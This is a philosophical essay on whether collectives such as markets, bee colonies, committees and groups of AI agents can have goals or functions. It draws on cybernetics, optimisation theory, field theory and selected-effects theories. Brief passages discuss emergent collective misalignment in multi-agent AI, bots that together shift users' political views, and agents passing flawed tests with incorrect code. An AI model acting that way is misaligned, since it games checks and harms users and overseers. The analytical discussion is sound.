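# When a System of Many Interacting AI Agents Can Be Said to Have Goals

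## What it means to say that a collective has a goal

People often talk about a group as though the group itself wanted something. They might say that a committee wants to cut costs, that a market wants growth, or that a group of AI agents (programs that plan and act in several steps, now mostly using a large language model to plan) wants to pass a test. These statements have the same form, but different sorts of fact may make them true.

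To say that the committee wants to cut costs plausibly means that its members passed a motion to do so and that its later decisions carry it out. A market has no such motion. "The market wants growth" could mean that most traders hope for growth, that trading tends to produce it, or that prices rise on news of it, and all of these could be true without the market wanting anything. In the case of the AI agents, suppose one writes code, another reviews it and another runs the tests. If the operator told all of them to get the code past the tests, "the group wants to pass" is probably just shorthand for what each agent is doing. But if the operator gave each agent only its own narrow job, and the code still ends up passing by one route or another, the group may have a goal that its parts lack.

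A *collective* is any set of interacting agents that one can consider a single system, whether or not it has goals. The agents in it are its *members*. The members' goals do not fully determine the collective's goals. For example, every member of a committee may privately want lower costs while the committee does nothing to lower them, because each member assumes that the others would object.

### Outcome, equilibrium, function, goal, intention

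An *outcome* is whatever results. When everyone in a business district drives home at five, the outcome is a traffic jam, though nobody was trying to cause one.

An *equilibrium* is an outcome that nothing inside the system tends to upset. Supermarket queues settle at roughly equal lengths because each shopper joins the shortest one. The shoppers want to get home, and none of them is aiming for equal queues. Equilibria are easy to mistake for goals because the system returns to them. If a crowd forms at one till, shoppers move to the others.

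A *function* is what a part or trait is for, such as pumping blood in the case of the heart. Not every useful outcome is a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the standard example that noses hold up glasses but are not for holding up glasses. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes functions from other useful outcomes, but most want an account that allows for malfunction, so that a heart that fails to pump is still for pumping.

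A *goal* is an outcome toward which a system directs its behaviour, as opposed to one that merely results. A system can have a goal that it will never reach. The philosopher Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a salmon swimming to the stream where it hatched has such a goal even if the stream has dried up in the meantime. Only things that do something can have goals. In Okasha's example, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

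A *conscious intention* is a goal that someone has in mind, such as writing an article. People disagree about whether there can be goals without minds. In *Teleology*, Tugby writes that a household thermostat is arguably a goal-directed system, though calling it one does not make it a purposeful agent. Okasha is more skeptical, because the things theorists have called goal-directed, including tissue repair, bird migration, engines and people writing articles, may have little in common beyond the reaction they provoke in human observers. If something does unite them, Okasha's best guess is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end point and helps to bring it about.

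Biologists add to the confusion by saying "goal" when they mean function. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may explain that the worker wants the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha notes that the bee does not really want anything. Hormones drive its behaviour, and saying it "wants" something is a way of describing what that behaviour evolved to do. This usage is harmless among biologists who know the convention, but less so in discussions of markets or AI systems, where there is no agreed convention.

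### The plankton that follow the light

For many behaviours the function and the goal are practically the same. In Okasha's example, a bird dances to attract mates, and attracting mates can be called either the function of the dance or its goal. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright described a case where the two differ. Freshwater plankton, small animals that drift in lakes, move up and down over the course of a day. According to Wright, their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which can be shown by experimenting with lamps, but the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant.

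Okasha accepts the lesson of the example but corrects its biology. Light is the main cue, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit, and the leading candidate is escape from predators. More recent fieldwork supports this. Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton*, lowered a camera 70 times through Lake Stechlin, a deep, clear lake in Germany with plenty of plankton-eating fish. They describe light as the main immediate trigger of the migration, and fish and ultraviolet radiation as the dangers that the animals avoid by going down in daytime. Oxygen never dropped low enough to matter for migration at any depth they measured. Hahn and Von Elert (2020), in *The impact of diel vertical migration on fatty acid patterns and allocation*, add that chemicals released by fish trigger the migration, as one would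 expect if it serves to avoid fish rather than to get oxygen. *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche* reports that migrating animals in the sea commonly stay below the depth where light falls to some threshold, and that they adjust quickly when clouds change the brightness.

So the plankton track light, and the main benefit is that fish don't eat them. Okasha treats safety as something that goes along with dim light, but dim water presumably hides the plankton, which would make safety a consequence of reaching it. Okasha also thinks that in such causal chains, if the later effect helps the animal survive, so does the earlier one, and that picking one link as "the" function is partly convention. On that view, the plankton's goal could also be its function. Claims about the goal and the function still rest on different evidence. In a tank with fish-scented water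 but no fish, the plankton could find the right light and gain nothing by it. One could use a lamp over the tank to find out what they track, but to learn what the tracking is for, one has to ask what it does for plankton that live with fish.

### When the attribution is meaningful

A meaningful claim that a collective has a particular goal must be one that could be false. It must also identify one goal rather than many, and predict something that a description of the members would leave out or make hard to see.

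Saying that a market wants whatever it does rules nothing out, so a person who says that a market seeks growth should be able to name something the market might do that would count against the claim. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an exact version of this problem. Economists and computer scientists often represent a goal by a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and they call an agent rational if it picks the action with the highest expected U. If U assigns the same number to every outcome, then every action is a best action, and any object, such as a brick, is a perfect maximiser of U. This model makes no false predictions about the brick because it is compatible with anything the brick might do.

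Identifying one goal is harder, because the same behaviour usually fits several. A committee that cancels all travel may be trying to save money or to cut emissions. A group of AI agents whose code passes every test may be aiming to pass the tests or to write correct code. Okasha thinks that attempts to infer goals from behaviour have largely failed at this step, because behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined. It helps to observe the collective in a situation where the candidate goals call for different actions. For the committee, this could be a choice between a cheap flight and an expensive train. For the agents, it could be a test with a mistake in it, so that only incorrect code can pass. Wright's lamps separate the plankton's candidate goals in the same way, by changing the light without changing the danger. A collective may still have several goals, since the evidence only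 has to favour the proposed goal over its rivals.

Saying that a collective has a goal is useful only if it helps predict what the collective does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey, observes that it may make little sense to treat one termite as though it aimed to build a mound, but that the same aim could be highly predictive of what the colony does. Someone who knew everything about every termite could perhaps work out the mound from that knowledge. But nobody knows that much, and a person who did might still fail to notice the mound among the movements, so it is enough that the pattern is "hard to see" from the individual termites. For AI agents, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that one cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from the individual agents alone. That is a reason to study the collective, but it is far from enough to show that the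 collective has a goal, since traffic jams are also hard to infer from individual drivers.

A goal attribution can meet all these criteria and still not satisfy a philosopher. Jørgensen and colleagues ask only whether treating a group as a rational, goal-directed agent predicts its behaviour, and they developed a formal test for this. Anyone who thinks a real goal requires an inner representation will also want to examine how the group works internally.

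### Purpose where there is none, and purpose that nobody notices

The more familiar mistake is to see too much purpose. Psychological studies that Okasha cites suggest that people do this from a young age, and complex behaviour makes the mistake more likely. When hunting, Portia spiders make detours around obstacles, even when they lose sight of the prey, and they scan the terrain beforehand as if planning a route. But experiments found that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision.

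Direct evidence shows that people make this mistake with markets and that it affects their forecasts. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, compared stock market commentary that describes prices as agents ("the Nasdaq climbed higher") with commentary that describes them as objects ("the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff") or uses no metaphor. Investors who read agent metaphors were more likely to expect the day's trend to continue. Economists have found that daily trends follow a random walk, meaning that today's direction does not predict tomorrow's, so this expectation had no basis. The study also found that end-of-day commentators on the television channel CNBC used agent metaphors more often on days when prices rose, especially when they rose steadily, perhaps because steady upward movement looks like a living thing trying to get somewhere. The study covers only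 daily price trends, so it leaves open whether markets have goals of some other kind.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a collective lacks a goal because none of its members has it. Anyone who reasons this way would miss the termites' mound, as well as the actor-critic system, a common machine learning design that Jørgensen and colleagues discuss. One component, the actor, picks actions that will get a high score from the other, the critic, which tries to predict a reward accurately. The two together pursue the reward, though neither component is itself maximising it.

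*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a hypothetical group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwelcome content, but together they systematically shift users' political views. As described, this shift could be a side effect of pursuing engagement rather than a goal of the group.

AI researchers have taken up the question because of cases like this. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple agents could combine into a collective agent without anyone intending it, with abilities and goals that none of its members has. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, call this emergent collective agency and define it in nearly the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that people might also build such agents on purpose, for instance as fully automated corporations. Safety checks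 on individual models could miss a collective goal. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that conformity can push a population of individually aligned agents (agents that behave acceptably on their own) into stable misaligned states, though a bad equilibrium does not by itself amount to a goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that none of the studies it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

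### Five collectives

An account of collective goals that works for termites may fail for committees, so it helps to test any account on very different kinds of collectives.

A market consists of buyers and sellers whose interests partly conflict. It has equilibria, and commentators describe it as wanting things, but nobody makes decisions on its behalf.

In a lake such as Stechlin, which holds algae, plankton and fish, the plankton's daily migration benefits the plankton but harms the fish that would eat them. It is not obvious what goal of the lake this migration could serve, although people say that lakes, like other ecosystems, aim at a balance.

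In a honeybee colony the members cooperate far more closely. In one of Tugby's examples, bees huddle together to keep warm. One can ask whether the warmth is for the sake of each bee or of the colony. The cooperation has limits, though, since some workers eat each other's eggs.

A committee has members with conscious intentions and a procedure for turning their votes into decisions. The members clearly have goals, but it is debatable whether the committee has any of its own.

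A group of AI agents may consist of copies of one model or of several different models, and its members usually get their tasks from instructions in plain language. Its operator can read the agents' messages to each other, change one agent's instructions and run the whole group again from the start, which nobody can do with a market or a lake.

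## Goals as outcomes that survive disturbance

Someone who runs a group of AI agents can start it from a worse position, or break something halfway through, and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. On one influential account, reaching the same outcome despite such disturbances is all a system needs to have a goal. This definition doesn't refer to minds, so it applies equally to machines, animals and collectives.

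### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

The account grew out of weapons research during the Second World War. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which proposed to study an object purely through its input (outside events that modify it) and its output (changes it produces in its surroundings). They explained purpose by negative feedback, in which some of the output returns as input and limits further output. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating, and the warmth of the room then causes it to turn the heating off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that calling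 a machine or an animal goal-directed meant nothing more than "purpose controlled by feed-back".

Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Richard Braithwaite (1953) developed the idea further. Sommerhoff wanted one account that would apply to people, organisms without intentions and machines. Braithwaite stressed that a goal-directed system can succeed in quite different environments, not only from different positions in one environment.

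The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the account its best-known form in a 1961 book and in lectures published in 1977. His first two conditions are *plasticity*, the system's ability to reach the same outcome by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistence*, its ability to make up for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. Tugby sets out the formal version, in which a system with parts A, B and C is in some state G. A then changes by enough to take the system out of G if B and C stayed as they were. The system is directed toward G if B and C change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back, and would do so for a range of such changes in A. The wider the range, the more goal-directed the system. Nagel kept words like "purpose" and "aim" out of the definition because he wanted to show that science could in principle replace talk of goals with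 talk of causes.

But a marble in a bowl seems to meet both conditions. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone flicks it, it rolls back. Nagel didn't want to say that the marble has a goal, so he adopted a third condition from Sommerhoff, *orthogonality*. The variables that keep the system on course must be independent, meaning that under the laws of nature, the value of one does not determine the value of another at the same moment. Nagel's example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates how much steam enters an engine. If the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

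A thermostat passes all three tests. Set to 20 degrees, it brings the room to about 20 whether the room starts at 12 or 17. If someone opens a window, the heating stays on longer. The temperature affects the boiler only because somebody installed a connection, so if someone cuts the wire, the room can be cold while the boiler is off.

Nagel's textbook case was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 percent. When the blood has too much or too little water, the kidneys, muscles and skin change what they are doing until the proportion is right again. Several organs can contribute, so the same result can be reached in several ways. The organs are also independent of the blood in the required sense, because the laws of physics alone do not make a kidney work harder when the blood is watery, and a kidney that has failed does not respond this way.

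The marble is different because its position determines the force on it. In a shallow bowl with height h(x) at horizontal distance x from the bottom, the sideways force on a marble of mass m is roughly −mg·h′(x), where g is gravitational acceleration and h′(x) is the bowl's slope at x. The force therefore cannot vary independently to compensate for a change in x.

Okasha calls orthogonality "somewhat obscure", and it is hard to say exactly what counts as disconnecting two variables. While a thermostat is working, the temperature determines what the boiler does about as tightly as the marble's position determines the force on it. The difference is probably that one can cut the thermostat's wire and still have a thermometer and a boiler, but can separate the force from the marble's position only by removing the bowl or gravity.

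Even if that is right, orthogonality does little to separate goals from equilibria in collectives. The supermarket queues meet all three conditions, though nobody is trying to even them out. They have plasticity and persistence, and no law of nature ties a shopper's choice to the lengths of the queues, since shoppers who could not see the queues might join any of them. Many other equilibria among agents who respond to what they perceive meet the conditions too. Nagel also required G to be distinctive of the system, part of what makes it the system it is, and equal queues are hardly distinctive in this way. But it is hard to say what is distinctive of a market, or of a group of AI agents, without already having a view about its goals.

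### Optimising systems

A definition very similar to the cybernetic one has since appeared in agent foundations, a field that looks for precise definitions of ideas such as agency and optimisation. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite perturbations along the way.

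One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the right answer. Each step subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from x, so a guess of 1 becomes 1.004 and keeps rising to about 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program will usually correct the new number and reach the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote their data in this way.

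Not every first guess leads to the positive square root of two, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, a guess of exactly zero never moves, and a guess above about 22.4 overshoots by more at every step. These guesses lie outside the basin, just as some disturbances can push a system too far for it to recover. Anyone who claims that a collective has a goal in this sense should therefore specify which disturbances it can absorb.

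Another example is a collective, a team of builders that Flint imagines sealed in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders put up new ones the next day. Flint counts the builders, the materials and the site together as one optimising system. That seems right, but every builder presumably intends to build the house in the blueprint, so the recovery does not show that the team has any goal beyond those its members share.

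The definition excludes systems that do not reach the same outcome after a disturbance. If someone nudges one of several moving billiard balls, they all come to rest somewhere else, and a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. This answers the objection that any system could be optimising for whatever it ends up doing, because a nudge would have changed where the balls came to rest. The definition also excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back a molecule that has escaped.

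Flint counts a ball rolling into a valley as a weak case of a system with a goal, and measures how weak it is. A barrier halfway down the slope would stop the ball, but a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The system with the robot survives many more kinds of disturbance, although it is also easier to break, since a small fault in the robot's code could ruin it. Flint also calls this system *retargetable*, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, while no comparably tiny change would do that to a ball rolling on its own.

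Retargetability might be more useful than robustness for deciding whether a collective has a goal of the more interesting kind. A system is retargetable if a small change would make it reliably produce a different outcome. Equal queues are fairly robust, but no small change would make shoppers reliably produce queues in the ratio of three to one. In some groups of AI agents, editing a line in one agent's instructions could redirect the whole group. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on agent foundations, classes simple attractors such as the ball as "boring optimization", since people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. If every system with a stable equilibrium has a goal to some degree, then "the market has a goal" is true but not very informative.

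Measuring the degree isn't straightforward either, because the size of the basin relative to the target depends on how one describes the system. For example, adding irrelevant variables that always settle to zero makes the basin larger, even though the system does nothing more impressive.

### Which objections a defender can answer

Okasha thinks attempts to define goals this way have failed because no version excludes the marble, identifies one goal among many, and also allows for goals the system never reaches.

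The marble is the least serious of these problems. A defender can exclude it by requiring orthogonality or negative feedback, or can follow Flint and say that it has a goal to a very small degree. Both answers have difficulties, but they are coherent, and few disputes about real collectives depend on whether a marble has a goal.

When several goals fit a system's behaviour, experiments can partly settle which one it has. A thermostat, for example, might aim to keep the room at 20 degrees, or only its own sensor. If someone holds a warm hand to the sensor in a cold room, the heating goes off, which favours the sensor. Rosenblueth and Wiener refused in 1950 to settle such questions by what the designer had in mind, because a weapon could turn out to be directed at targets its designers never intended. The same could obviously happen with a group of AI agents. But experiments cannot separate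 every pair of candidate goals. In an intact thermostat with a metal strip as its sensor, keeping the strip at 20 degrees and keeping it at a certain curvature always go together. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict the thermostat, but it does to anyone who thinks there must be a single correct answer.

Goals that the system never reaches are the most serious problem for this account. A homing missile that chases a decoy is still aiming at the aircraft, and Okasha's salmon is still heading for its stream after the stream has dried up. Neither reaches its goal at all, let alone by several routes. The obvious reply is to look at what the system would have done in other conditions. If the stream had been flowing, the salmon would have reached it, even if it had to swim around obstacles.

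Tugby explains why this reply does not rescue the definition. Suppose that a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, with the goal of getting out. One would expect it to leave if the door opened, but if it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold and decide to stay. The reply then wrongly implies that the dog was trying to stay in the cave all along. Adding "provided that the dog's goal does not change" makes the definition circular. Restricting the claim to ideal conditions does not help, because one has to know what the dog wants in order to know which conditions are ideal. It also seems natural to say that the dog would leave *because* it wants to get out, in which case the goal explains what the dog would do and cannot simply consist in it. Some theorists therefore add that the system must contain a representation of its goal, as the setting on a thermostat's dial might be.

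So the defender probably cannot keep the account as the definition Nagel wanted, but it holds up much better as a way of finding goals. Tugby holds that patterns of behaviour, including what a system would do in other circumstances, can be evidence of a goal without being what the goal consists in. Nagel rejected the rival theory that an inner program makes a process goal-directed, partly because nobody can observe the program. Okasha replies with a similar distinction between how people detect goals and what makes something a goal.

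The evidence produces false positives such as the queues, and it also misses some goals. Okasha points out that people often pursue something briefly and then give up or change their minds. Similarly, a group of AI agents that abandons a task at the first obstacle may still have had that task as its goal.

### Direction from a surrounding field

Nagel and Flint describe what goal-directed systems do but leave open how they do it. Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea propose an answer, which they call field theory, in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023). They claim that a goal-directed thing always moves within a larger physical structure, a *field*, that directs it. Sea turtles, for example, find the beach where they hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. The field surrounds a turtle wherever it drifts, so the turtle can start from many places and recover from detours.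 Mechanisms inside the turtle let it respond to the field, but it cannot determine its location from those mechanisms alone.

The experimental evidence comes from dung beetles. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung walks away from the pile in a very straight line, before other beetles can steal the ball. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles lost their way. Babcock and McShea conclude that the light overhead guides them. It does guide them as a compass would, but it would work just as well for a beetle walking toward the pile. Which way the beetle goes depends on the beetle. The experiment shows that the beetle needs the field, but leaves open whether the goal comes from the field.

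The field can also be inside an organism, as long as it is larger than the part it directs. In an embryo, chemical gradients spread over many cells and steer each one. Babcock and McShea also cite the biologist Michael Levin's experiments on flatworms. After electrical manipulation, a flatworm without its head and tail can grow back with two heads, and it will do so again if cut the same way, although its genes have not changed. Babcock and McShea think a bioelectric field directs the regrowth. *Mind Everywhere* draws the opposite lesson from experiments on bioelectric networks. It argues that fields and other explanations without mental concepts are inadequate, and that we should describe the tissue in mental terms.

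A herd of caribou is the most interesting case for collectives. At their summer peak, the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic weigh about 96 million pounds in total and can take 300 millilitres of blood from a single caribou in a day. The herd moves toward places with fewer mosquitoes. Babcock and McShea argue that the mosquito population is a "mosquito field" because it surrounds the herd and steers it much as a chemical gradient steers cells, even though no individual mosquito directs the herd. Their other examples include advertising and social and political fields.

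Field theory neatly explains some cases of missing goals. If a turtle's beach had washed away, the magnetic field would presumably still lead the turtle to the same spot. But the theory, like Nagel's, doesn't settle whether the turtle was heading for a beach or for a location.

Critics complain that too much counts as goal-directed under field theory, in which even a marble in a bowl or a rock falling down a well has a goal to a minimal degree. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, argues that the theory overlooks the difference between *terminal* and *targeted* processes. Terminal processes run toward greater disorder, as when a cup of coffee cools to room temperature. Targeted processes, such as those in a living body, use the same physical tendencies to stay away from that end state. García-Valdecasas also thinks field theory cannot explain how living things produce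 their own sources of guidance.

No direct reply seems to have appeared, but Babcock and McShea had already answered the general charge. They say that the concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which few people object to, and that the rock and the turtle differ in degree. McShea and Babcock also reject a sharp division between systems that can intend, seek or prefer and systems that cannot. The appeal to degrees seems fair for rocks but is less satisfying for collectives, because people want to know what kind of goal they are dealing with, and a low score on a scale would not tell them. The distinction between terminal and targeted processes does not settle that either, since thermodynamics is not what makes queues even out. García-Valdecasas's point about who produces the guidance is more useful, and it is close to a distinction that Babcock and McShea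 draw.

### Whose goal is it?

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish being goal-directed from being self-directed. They compare a swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current with one who swims away from shore to escape noisy children. Something in the surroundings directs both swimmers, but only the second is acting as an agent in leaving the shore, because that swimmer's own wants control the movement. Their evolutionary example is rails, a group of birds that have repeatedly lost the ability to fly on the Aldabra atoll. They regard this trend as goal-directed, but not as something the rails are doing as agents, because the direction comes from the island's ecology.

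Partly in answer to earlier critics such as Deacon and García-Valdecasas (*A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, 2023), they add that a field can be outside the part it directs but inside the same larger system, in which case the system is directing itself.

Suppose twenty AI agents share a list of the tests their code fails. Each agent has instructions to pick a test from the list and fix whatever makes it fail. If someone deletes some working code, new failures appear on the list and the agents fix them. The group keeps returning to code that passes every test, although no agent has instructions about the code as a whole.

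It would be odd to attribute this goal to the page. Babcock and McShea insist that fields need no intentions, and the page has no intention that the tests pass, just as the sky has no intention that a beetle keep its dung. Each agent has only the narrower goal of fixing a particular test. Whether the group has the wider goal depends largely on whether the page is part of the group. If an operator writes the list by hand, the direction comes from outside, and the wider goal is most naturally the operator's. If the agents run the tests and update the page themselves, the page belongs to the collective, and Babcock and McShea's account implies that the collective is to some degree directing itself. Traders likewise both produce and respond to a market price, although that alone does not show what outcome, if any, the price directs them toward.

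Babcock and McShea admit that such boundaries can be hard to draw. They suggest that some insect colonies may themselves be the agent for many behaviours, with a single ant mainly a part of the colony. Flint would go further and say that there is often no answer to which part is doing the optimising. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the part doing the earning.

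One can at least experiment with AI agents. Babcock and McShea say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. An operator could add a false failure to the page and see whether the agents go after it, which would show that the page controls them. The operator could then delete the page. If the agents make a new one and carry on, the collective is maintaining its own guidance. If they turn to unrelated work, the direction came from whoever kept the page there. Oddly, Babcock and McShea would have to say that each agent then has more agency than before, just as they say a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient because nothing steers it there, even though it eventually starves.

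## Functions that come from selection

Suppose the agents sharing a list of failed tests make a new list whenever somebody deletes it. The history of this habit might explain it. The operator may have tried several ways of organising the group and kept this one because the list helped the code pass its tests. The list would then exist because of something it does, and many philosophers of biology think this is what makes an effect a function.

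### Effects that explain their causes

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from having a heart. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why people have noses, so holding up glasses fails the first condition. The analysis applies to doorbells as well as hearts, since neither condition mentions biology. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate.

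Christopher Boorse argued in 1976 that Wright's account covers too much. In one of his examples, a hose carrying chlorine gas to a laser springs a leak, and the gas knocks out the scientist who built the laser before they can fix the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, so Wright's conditions imply that the leak's function is to release gas. If obesity persists because it prevents exercise, the conditions also imply that its function is to prevent exercise.

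Collectives contain many things like the leak. One is the silence of the committee members who privately want lower costs. It continues because it hides their agreement, but it would be strange to say that the silence is *for* hiding it.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander kept Wright's idea but required a history of selection. According to Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions*, an item has the function F, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and it exists because they did F. Neander tied functions more closely to genes. For her, the function of a heart is whatever hearts did that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for hearts. Philosophers call such an effect a *selected effect*. The leak has no selected effect, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that spread by knocking out scientists.

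Zebra stripes are the standard example. Biting flies seem to avoid landing on stripes, so striped zebras presumably suffered fewer bites and left more offspring, and stripes became common. The function of the stripes is therefore to deter flies. Stripes also please tourists, but that effect is accidental. An effect of stripes can explain why zebras have them because the stripes of past zebras explain the stripes of present ones.

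The theory also allows for malfunction, because a heart's function comes from its history and remains even when the heart can no longer pump. A trait can even have a function it rarely performs, as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg though most never do.

One objection to defining functions by selection is that William Harvey knew the function of the heart more than two centuries before Darwin published the theory of natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Millikan holds that "function" is a theoretical term, so what people meant by it does not settle what functions are. Neander analyses the concept of function, but only as present-day biologists use it. Both replies seem to work for hearts, but they make it harder to apply the word to collectives. Anyone who claims that a feature of a committee has a function in this sense has to find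 a process that selected it.

### Lasting instead of reproducing

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) argues that a trait's function is the activity that caused it either to reproduce more or to last longer than its alternatives in a population. Committees and firms don't have offspring in any ordinary sense, but on this theory their traits could still have functions.

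Garson's main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. In the 1960s, experimenters covered one eye of newborn kittens, and over the next few months most of the cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. The active connections must have driven out the inactive ones, because disuse alone didn't have this effect when both eyes were covered. Those kittens kept cells that responded to either eye. Synapses don't have offspring, but the surviving ones are there because they carried visual information, and Garson concludes that carrying it is their function.

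Millikan can reach nearly the same result by arguing that the brain's general ability to rewire itself evolved by ordinary natural selection, and that a synapse can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. Garson finds this argument needlessly roundabout. The disagreement matters more for firms than for brains, because competition among firms is not the product of an evolved mechanism for pruning them. If lasting longer cannot create functions by itself, much less of what goes on in an economy has functions.

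But rocks also differ in how long they last. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, and nobody thinks that hardness has a function there. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replied that in a real population, most members affect most others, whereas in a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch. This reply didn't work either because, as other critics pointed out, any rock can hit any other in a rockfall or a tumbling machine.

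In a later paper Garson therefore changed the definition of a population. Its members must be of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using resources that the others also need. Animals at a water hole meet this condition, but rocks don't. Bourrat (2021) had asked why one shouldn't accept that rocks have functions and call the case uninteresting. Garson answers that a definition of function should fit how biologists use the word, and they don't say that a rock has malfunctioned when it erodes.

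Ford Doolittle and Frédéric Bouchard give persistence an even larger role. Doolittle argued in 2014 that features which promote survival will become more common among survivors even without competition or reproduction, and that this is a kind of natural selection. Selection could then act on the biosphere as a whole, although there is only one. Bouchard proposed that the function of a part of an ecosystem is how it helps that ecosystem outlast others. Garson objects that Bouchard's account defines functions by future effects rather than past ones, so it cannot explain why the part is there. He also objects that ecosystems do not obviously form populations. In *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology* (2025), Dussault and Bouchard grant that Garson's theory avoids some of the objections to applying selected effects to ecology.

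Doolittle is probably right that survivors tend to have features that helped them survive, but this is also true of rocks on a beach, where hardness helps a rock last. If a function is only a feature that helped something survive, then calling hardness a function only repeats that it helped the rock last.

### When the advantage keeps changing

The zebra example assumes that stripes stayed useful as they spread. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, argue that selected effects explain traits only under restrictive assumptions like this one. If the flies also evolve, and come to prefer whichever pattern is most common, stripes protect zebras only while stripes are rare. A biologist would then explain the success of stripes by their rarity. The standard definition leaves out rarity and still implies that the function of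 stripes is to deter flies.

A real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches are aggressive and take nesting holes from black-headed finches, which put more effort into raising their young. When red-headed finches are common, they waste much of their energy fighting each other.

Biologists model such cases with the Hawk-Dove game. Two hawks fight over something worth V, and the loser is harmed by an amount C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves share, getting V/2 each. If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk can expect p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove (1 − p)V/2. When C is larger than V, these expected gains are equal at p = V/C, and the population settles there. About a quarter of wild Gouldian finches have red heads. If these are the hawks, this simplified model would imply that the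 harm from losing a fight is four times the value of a nesting hole.

The function of red-headed finches' aggression is presumably to win nesting holes. Christie and colleagues object that this does not explain why a quarter of the finches are red-headed, or why both red-headed and black-headed finches exist. In some models, the red-heads would die out without the black-heads.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function only has to be part of the explanation. Even for a simple trait, the full explanation includes its genetic basis and the alternatives that were available. Once the finches have settled at the stable mixture, aggression persists because it wins nesting holes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson instead replied that Christie and colleagues had misidentified what functions are supposed to explain.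 Garson argues that in the long debate about final causes, one often has to cite a partial contribution to fitness even if the full explanation is more complicated.

Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, asks why anyone should single out selected effects if many other factors are just as necessary to the explanation. Part of the answer is that a function has to be an effect of the trait, which rules out most of the other factors. But the harm that red-headed finches do to one another is also an effect of their aggression, and it helps to explain why there aren't more of them. A defender of the theory has to add that an effect counts only if it helps to keep the trait in the population. That seems reasonable, and I doubt the finches are a serious problem for the theory.

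Okasha thinks the serious problem comes from populations that never settle. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males defend large territories and defeat the less aggressive blue-throated males. Blue-throated males defeat yellow-throated males, which look like females and sneak matings in the orange-throated males' territories. Each type becomes common and then loses ground to the type that beats it. At any time most males are using a losing strategy, so Okasha doubts that the strategies have functions. The theory implies that they do, because each was advantageous at some point. Requiring a function to be useful now would make functions appear and disappear as the population cycles.

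### Routines that keep a firm alive

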